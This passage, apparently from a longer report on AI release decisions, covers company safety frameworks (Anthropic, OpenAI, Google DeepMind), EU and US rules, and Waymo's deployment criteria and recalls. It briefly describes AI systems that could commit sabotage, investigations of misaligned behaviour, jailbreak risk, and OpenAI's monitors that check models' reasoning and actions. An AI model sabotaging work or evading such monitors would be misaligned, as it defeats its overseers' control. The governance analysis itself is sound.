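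If a review costs the shop €2,000 and one harmful change goes unnoticed each year, costing €600 a month, the best interval between reviews is about nine months. If the harm were 100 times greater, the interval would shrink to a tenth of that, or about 27 days. The formula assumes that each review finds the problem and that finding it stops the harm. It doesn't work for a one-time catastrophe, because a review afterwards comes too late.

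Event triggers can reopen a decision much faster, but only if somebody notices the event and is willing to call it a trigger. The person who decides whether a change is "minor" often wants to avoid the delay that a major one would bring. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that there is no such thing as a small launch. But treating every change as major would also cause delays, which could be as long as a year for medical devices.

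A decision should have both event triggers and date triggers, because the two fail in different ways. Even if no event has occurred, a full review should take place by a set date, which can be based on the reporting intervals in developers' policies and the EU code. For further training and new permissions, the software can enforce the trigger by blocking any configuration that nobody has approved, which is more reliable than expecting engineers to remember the rule.

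### What can be withdrawn

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, one of its tools or a customer's access, but it cannot undo some of the model's effects, just as it cannot recall open weights once they are released. A user may have already followed the model's advice, the model may have revealed a secret, or an attacker may have learned a method from it. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it could not undo the conversations that users had had with the newer version in the previous days.

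To reverse an update, the developer also has to keep the old version in working order and check that it is still acceptable, because it may contain flaws that the update repaired. This is easier for Fibresolve because version 1 already runs as the fallback for patients with incomplete records. Going back is much harder for a hospital that has replaced its triage nurses with an AI system, because it can switch off the system in a minute but may need months to hire the nurses back.

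The time needed to withdraw a system should influence the original decision to release it. Suppose a bad release does €10,000 of damage a day and delaying the release would cost €50,000. If the team can detect the problem and withdraw the system within five days, the possible loss is €50,000, and the stopping rule permits release up to a 50% chance that the risk is unacceptable. If it takes 95 days, the possible loss is €950,000 and the limit falls to 5%. A team can find out which timescale is realistic by rehearsing a withdrawal before release, including during night and weekend shifts, when the people who know how to do it may be at home.

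## Written rules of AI developers and governments

The shop can write its rule for withdrawing the refund agent in two sentences. If the agent pays 14 or more ineligible requests in a month, the head of payments must switch off automatic refunds. Only the managing director may switch them back on. This covers what triggers action, what must happen and who decides, and it allows no exceptions. AI developers and governments have written much longer rules for much larger risks, usually with exceptions. Some of these rules only require a developer to publish its reasoning, while others let somebody outside the company block a release.

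### Anthropic's fixed levels

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy on catastrophic risks from its own models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

The policy paired capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), fixed sets of safeguards. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon needed the third level, ASL-3, which included filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. If ASL-3 wasn't ready, Anthropic had to find temporary measures that gave the same assurance, or restrict or withdraw the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the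 employee in charge of the policy, made the decision.

Even this version allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic could also change the requirements. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders, such as employees able to steal a model, from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. It reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. This is plausible, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first put ASL-3 into effect, so an outsider could hardly tell whether it did so because it had analyzed the risk better or because it had not met the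 requirement.

The tests were hard to specify in advance too. The first version of the policy specified some of them, along with a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold, because it didn't think the science could support a precise margin. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) also admits lapses in the first year. It completed one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests, and in one area had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin.

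By February 2026 the thresholds had become difficult to apply. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but it found a crossing increasingly hard to rule out and the assessment more subjective than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company expects to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The fourth revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps this division:

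| What triggers action | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| The model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument, but covering well-resourced teams |
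| People rely heavily on AI systems that could commit sabotage with lasting consequences | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
| AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test alignment | A strong argument covering all users, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

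The second and third columns can differ widely. For new weapons, Anthropic expects its industry recommendation to require roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND. That level is meant to resist most operations by leading state attackers. For itself, Anthropic plans only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It could therefore cross this threshold, do everything it has planned and still fall short of what it thinks the industry should do.

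#### Moving the triggers

Anthropic has revised two of the four triggers since February. Originally, a model met the threshold for new weapons if it could significantly help a team with, for example, expert support and moderate resources, and the potential damage was far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the model must be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, with potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new wording requires less damage but more help from the model, so a model could cross one version of the threshold and not the other.

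Anthropic's threshold for automated research has changed twice. Under version 3.0, the threshold was met if a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Under version 3.4, either of two conditions is enough. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

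Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, which combines computing power with better algorithms, a year at the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace with two baselines, the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former pace, and AI restores it. AI has then doubled the pace relative to the first baseline but not the second, because progress is no faster than before.

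Anthropic defends this on the grounds that such a trend may continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. That makes sense for the threshold's stated purpose, but the threshold would give no warning that a company had come to depend on its own models for half its progress. Such dependence is a reason for concern about sabotage even if the pace of progress stays constant.

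#### Reports and decisions

Anthropic's main duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers the models' abilities and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a report with each release, but it must publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

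Those 30 days can begin after the model is in use. The US military standard described earlier requires an official to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, whereas here the public explanation can come weeks after exposure. Anthropic also promises to review, in the next Risk Report, how it made certain internal deployment decisions and whether they still appear reasonable. This review is useful for learning, but it doesn't protect anyone before it takes place.

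The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide on development and deployment. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, measured against other developers' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The trust's outside trustees can elect some of the company's directors. The marginal risk argument is the most open to abuse, so it is sensible to require more people to approve it, following the military's principle that larger risks need approval from more senior people.

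Outside experts must review an Anthropic report if it covers a model above the automated research threshold and leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The trust can request a review in other cases, and since April it has had to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can criticise the company in public but can't stop a release. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, which makes it harder for executives to hide a weak argument.

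Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how the company assessed one of them. In February, Anthropic set a goal for its own search for jailbreaks to match or outperform everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding them. It compared an automated system with bounties run between April and September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. The comparison is reasonable, but Anthropic set the goal, built the system and judged the result itself.

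### The dispute over pausing

Under the old policy, missing safeguards meant that Anthropic had to stop unless an exception applied. The new one commits it to delay only in specified situations, all of which involve a model above the automated research threshold:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
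| All close competitors can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A close competitor cannot make such an argument, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment, although Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The third situation is probably the most dangerous and may also be the most common. If Anthropic has five close competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all five do so is only 33%. Even in the first situation, the delay can last only as long as the lead, so a company four months ahead has not committed to spending six months repairing its safeguards. A model that crosses only a weapons threshold triggers none of these delays.

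Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if one company pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies determine how fast the field moves. The company that paused also loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

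In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, gives the policy a mixed review. It values the Risk Reports and the Roadmap for their transparency, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate countermeasures. On balance, it would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't follow.

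This last argument depends on how likely Anthropic was to break the old commitment. A promise that a company will break is worse than none, because others may rely on it. But a public promise also makes the company more likely to act as promised, since employees can cite it and executives would have to explain a breach. By giving up the promise beforehand, Anthropic avoids that pressure when it would matter most.

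Zvi Mowshowitz has a more basic objection to Anthropic's strategy, which depends on a "race to the top" in which the company stays near the front and others copy its good practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he accepts that this sometimes works, but he considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence, so he doesn't think they justify the additional speed that its participation causes. He also observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, which is a reason to want commitments rather than discretion.

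An argument by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the case for abandoning the promise less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the forces that make competitors copy good practices as very strong. For example, when job candidates say they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, other companies almost always become more interested in it. If he is right, competitors might also copy a commitment to pause, and a unilateral pause would be less futile than the policy implies. But they may be less willing to copy a pause, because it would require a far greater sacrifice than most practices they might adopt to attract staff. There is little evidence on this, because no leading developer has tested it with a long pause.

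Anthropic has always kept the right to stop voluntarily, and version 3.1 made this explicit. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow it down. In late November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. The weaker commitment didn't prevent this pause. But Anthropic described the training delay as proactive rather than a response to a security or safety risk, so the episode is little evidence of what the company would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

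The same announcement included a much clearer rule, under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses newly trained AI to research future models. The rule has a definite trigger and period, but it is voluntary, so the company can change it. Further rules may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to produce a policy framework on the speed of AI development by January 15, 2027.

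### OpenAI's framework and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds in each of its tracked areas. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so safeguards must also be in place during development. The framework does not specify the safeguards for Critical models, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them.

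At OpenAI, a panel of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Separating the recommendation from the decision creates a record of any disagreement, but everyone involved belongs to the company or its board.

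OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than those Anthropic sets for continuing alongside a careless competitor, although OpenAI still judges whether it has met them.

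In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds largely written in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite had not appeared by 9 November. For the preceding month, OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom lists system cards, reports on online abuse and a new specification of how its models should behave, but no new framework.

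OpenAI therefore had to apply the old framework to Astra, its first Critical model. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. The company had to specify the safeguards for this level when it already had a model that needed them. Those safeguards may be good, but writing a criterion at that point loses much of the advantage of setting it in advance.

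Meanwhile, OpenAI has introduced several rules outside the framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system required for advanced models that can use external tools. Classifiers check for suspicious activity, and automated investigators then examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Constantin says it requires about 20% more computing, which suggests that OpenAI is serious about the monitoring, whatever happens to the framework.

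The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reports another addition, a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. It is part of the infrastructure the models run on, so each research team doesn't have to build its own. Somebody still has to give the command, so if an alert takes the full 30 minutes, stopping the model in 35 seconds rather than five minutes shortens the total delay only slightly.

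The largest change may be to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The ideal is a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour, and it was still working on a framework to formalise these practices. IT之家 reported that by November OpenAI was requiring stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepted that this would slow its releases.

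### Google DeepMind's framework

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also starts with capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, and the framework includes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. It defines several of the levels partly by the additional expected harm a model could enable, which makes them closer to risk thresholds than if they only listed abilities.

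The company runs early-warning tests for signs that a model is approaching a level. Once a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. For the levels concerning AI research, the same requirement applies to large-scale internal use. This is one of the clearer gates in a company policy because it specifies the document, the decision and when the decision must be made.

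Google DeepMind's framework is less precise about what counts as adequate, and the reviewers work for the company whose product they review. The framework also presents its security levels partly as recommendations for the whole industry, since protecting one company's model achieves less if an equally capable one is easy to steal elsewhere. Anthropic faces the same collective action problem, but Google DeepMind didn't respond to it with a separate table of promises.

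### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment mentioned earlier, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in safety-critical industries and fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

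A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so a developer could improve a lot just by copying its competitors but would still fall far short of the full standard. Nearly all the companies lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, capability thresholds for pausing development, and a systematic way to find unknown risks.

The low scores partly reflect the choice of criteria. Campos and Papadatos worked on both this assessment and the risk management framework described earlier, so the assessment partly measures how far companies are from the framework's proposals. Some of those proposals, such as quantifying catastrophic risks, are much harder to carry out for AI than for an oil platform. But that difficulty doesn't explain the missing pause thresholds, because a company can describe in words when it would stop.

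The scores also measure only what companies write, not whether they follow it. A developer with a vague policy and cautious managers could behave better than one with an excellent policy that its staff ignore. The assessment also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy. That version's Risk Reports might have raised Anthropic's score on some criteria, and its weaker pause commitment might have lowered it on others.

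### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's code of practice follows the assurance cycle more closely than any of the company frameworks. A company that signs its safety and security chapter takes these steps for systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models:

1. It defines measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. Estimates of risk or a model's tendencies can supplement them.
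2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable.
3. It compares the model with the tiers and leaves a safety margin for poor elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that may work less well than expected.
4. It decides whether each risk, and the systemic risk as a whole, is acceptable.
5. It proceeds with development, release or use only if the answer is yes.

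If the answer is no, or soon will be, the company must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. It may have to add safeguards or restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model, and then repeat the identification, analysis and comparison. Because the code covers both individual risks and the overall risk, a company can't pass just by keeping each risk slightly below its limit.

The company still defines the tiers and makes the decision. It gives a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it releases the model, or in some cases shortly afterwards, but it doesn't have to wait for approval. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months. Duties are lighter for models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. This is reasonable if the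 comparison is sound, but it reintroduces the danger of a moving baseline.

Meta declined to sign the code. A company that doesn't sign must still assess and mitigate systemic risks under the AI Act, but it has to show in some other way that it has done so.

#### What the Commission can stop

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the company to mitigate the risk. It can also require a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

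The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion, large enough to influence a release decision.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can block a model, but developers don't need its approval before release. The Commission then needs evidence and time to act, so its order may come too late to contain open weights. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

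### Article 9 and high-risk systems

A separate part of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under intended use and foreseeable misuse, and add what it learns from monitoring after release.

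The order of mitigation is nearly the same as in Guide 51, with training added to the information for users where appropriate. Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance. The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be acceptable.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk, so the provider has to choose and defend one. For many high-risk systems, including most hiring software, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself. National authorities can later investigate and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system. These powers go further than a duty to publish, but the provider usually still makes the first go or no-go decision.

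An exception covers systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement and must document it, but it can't use the exception for a system that profiles people. A company that sells a tool for sorting job applications therefore has a reason to describe the tool as clerical, and the authority may discover that the description is wrong only after people have lost their chance of a job.

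Article 9 doesn't yet apply. Its duties were due to apply in August 2026 for most systems on the high-risk list, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, providers can use the article as a guide, but authorities can't penalise them for ignoring it.

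### US federal agencies as users

A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, sets a strict rule for the government's own use of "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that determines who gets a disability payment would be an example.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before they use it, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also provide human oversight, give affected people a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. They had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it until it does.

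A missing safeguard therefore leads to a no-go even if no one has proved that the system caused harm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system, the reverse of Anthropic's position when a competitor is close behind. The difference is easier for a government agency to accept because it can usually return to its previous way of making decisions without a rival taking its place.

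An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must document the reasons, report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and track it. Limited pilots can also proceed without the full set of practices under certain conditions, and the memorandum excludes national security systems. Each agency also decides whether its own AI is high-impact, so an official who wants to keep a system may find it easier to argue that it isn't high-impact than to ask for a waiver.

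The rule stops one customer from using a system but does not directly affect whether a company may release a model. For a supplier that depends on federal contracts, this restriction could matter more than a fine.

### California, New York and Illinois

State laws differ in whether they regulate the developer of a model or the people who use it. California and New York have rules for frontier developers, while Illinois regulates the use of AI in employment.

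| | California | New York | Illinois employment rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Main target | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large frontier developers | Employers that use AI in decisions such as hiring and dismissal |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Notify workers and applicants; avoid uses of AI that discriminate |
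| Direct limit on release or use | No advance approval of a model | No advance approval of a model | Prohibits discriminatory use |

California's law lets the state penalise a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The risk of a penalty discourages companies from ignoring their policies, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

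The document that the state enforces may also differ from the developer's better-known policy. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law. Readers need to check both documents to know whether a promise is enforceable.

New York came closer to blocking releases directly. A bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" would have been difficult to interpret, but a court could have ruled on whether a risk met that standard. The governor and legislature later agreed on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

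The Illinois rule applies regardless of how capable a model is. An employer that used the screening system from the earlier example, which wrongly rejected more qualified women than men, could break the law even though the system made fewer mistakes overall. Under this rule, unequal errors are a separate ground for objection, and a framework for catastrophic risks would miss them.

### Proposals for a stronger gate

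Leading US developers also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, promising to police themselves. The heads of two of these companies have since asked for rules that would also bind their competitors. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of AI's self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development across the industry. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. According to Scripps News, he also wants the risk assessments to cover models that companies use only internally, and wants to make testing by government agencies or third parties mandatory.

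OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first threshold, the priority would be whether people can still monitor a model's behaviour. Shared thresholds would address the complaint that a careful company only loses ground to careless ones.

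Perplexity is attractive because developers can measure it early and easily, without building a test for every possible harm. But it is a less direct measure of harm than the capability thresholds in today's frameworks. Two models could predict text equally well and differ greatly in how safely they use a computer network, and a new tool could make a model more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Developers could reasonably use perplexity to trigger closer testing, but a decision to proceed would still need evidence about the model's behaviour and safeguards, and an authority that can refuse permission when the evidence is inadequate.

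## Two complete cycles: driverless cars and a welfare-fraud model

California already has such an authority for driverless cars, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under its rules, nobody may deploy an autonomous vehicle on public roads, outside testing, until the DMV approves the manufacturer's application. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has over 4,000 cars in California and several other states. Most of its releases have ended in a go, although the DMV withdrew part of its permission to deploy in November 2026. Amsterdam's decision on Smart Check, a model the city had built to select welfare applications for investigation, was a no-go.

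### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which means that the risk left after mitigation is low enough to accept. Like Guide 51's similar definition of safety, it doesn't specify how low that is. UN and EU rules for automated driving use the same idea. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), both take human driving as the baseline but leave it unclear how developers should handle anything beyond accident statistics. For example, a car that never hits anyone but regularly blocks fire engines would be hard to judge under these rules.

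Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out how Waymo, their employer, applies the standard. It reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have finished the hazard analyses and verified the resulting safety requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
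| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests |
| Collision avoidance | How the car handles other people's mistakes, compared with a model of an alert, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or drives too slowly |
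| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each reported bug, judged by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
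| Risk management | Whether every remaining risk above "very low" has been through review, within a deadline |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring finds new risks in service and can suspend operations |

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, while others measure whether the company has completed its planned work. Waymo doesn't combine them into one score because it believes such different risks can't yet be fully added together. No criterion formally outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked deployments. Decision-makers therefore have more discretion than they would if any failure blocked release.

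Waymo sets or reconfirms the target for each criterion before the review begins, but the paper doesn't include the targets. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo measures without knowing what result would count as a failure.

The evidence comes from simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads, the three kinds of testing listed in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). On a closed course, testers can stage a conflict that would be too dangerous on a street, and a simulation can repeat it with hundreds of small variations. Scenario tests like these inform the criteria for collision avoidance, traffic rules and vulnerable road users. Driving on public roads exposes the cars to situations that testers didn't think to stage.

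Waymo combines several of these sources to predict collision risk. It takes collisions and near-collisions from testing and past service, and simulates how those events could have turned out differently. If a car narrowly missed a cyclist, for example, a simulation could estimate whether the new software would have hit them. Some of the data comes from versions already in service, and that data is relevant only to the extent that the new version drives the same way.

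### Kalra and Paddock's calculation

Driving the cars until their death rate is known would be simpler, but it would take hundreds of millions of miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates the distance from the rate for human drivers in the United States, who were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 / 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016) estimates that this would take more than 12 years for 100 cars driving day and night, or six weeks for 10,000 cars. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

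Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much longer. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one would take 225 years. Kalra's 100 cars would drive about 5 billion miles in that time (the article prints 500 billion, which doesn't fit its figure of 225 years). Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44. In a smaller sample, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

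Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving before release can't by itself provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Kalra also saw a danger in demanding too much proof, because widespread use would be the real test, and very strict standards might prevent it.

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly reached the first figure, as its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But at the human rate, only three deaths would be expected over that distance, and Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The total also combines years of different software versions, and the cars drove on city streets, whereas the figure of 1.09 covers all kinds of roads. At Waymo's current rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, a single version would need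 more than a year to drive 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably replace its software several times in that period.

### Approval and its conditions

Waymo turns the evidence into a decision at three levels. Each criterion has an owner, who proposes targets and writes a report on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves both the targets and the release, and is accountable for the whole process.

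The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage and divide that mileage among cities. These are forms of conditional go. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of injury crashes, currently 0.67 per million miles, without anyone noticing. Over a quarter's 50 million miles, it would cause about 33 additional injury crashes. If the board first allowed only 1 million miles, the expected increase would be less than one crash.

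A small rollout limits the harm, but it can miss the problem. Even at the doubled rate, the first million miles would have a 26% chance of passing without an injury crash. Waymo therefore needs to track events that happen more often than crashes, such as near-collisions and improper stops, to check the predictions behind the approval.

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats this analysis before it makes safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces a new vehicle. Between reviews, the field safety team can have the service fully or partly suspended. Some changes also need outside approval. In August 2026, for example, California's utilities regulator approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

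### The record since release

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that, on the streets where Waymo has data, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were down 95%.

Waymo raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

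An outside comparison, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. IIHS is the research institute of the US car insurers, and its study covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. In Austin their overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage figures.

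These figures are strong evidence about surface streets, but Waymo's human benchmarks leave out freeways. The company began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025, and its most serious regulatory problems arose there.

### Repairs that didn't hold

In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways because they had trouble with construction zones. It recalled 3,871 vehicles the following month. By then, its cars had driven onto closed highways at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*. Such a recall usually means a software update, since the company owns the fleet.

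The cars returned to freeways after Waymo took corrective action. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, the DMV called driverless Waymos an "imminent hazard" and banned them from the state's freeways, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates that its repairs work. Waymo then stopped freeway service in other states too, and on 19 November it filed another recall before it had finished developing the repair.

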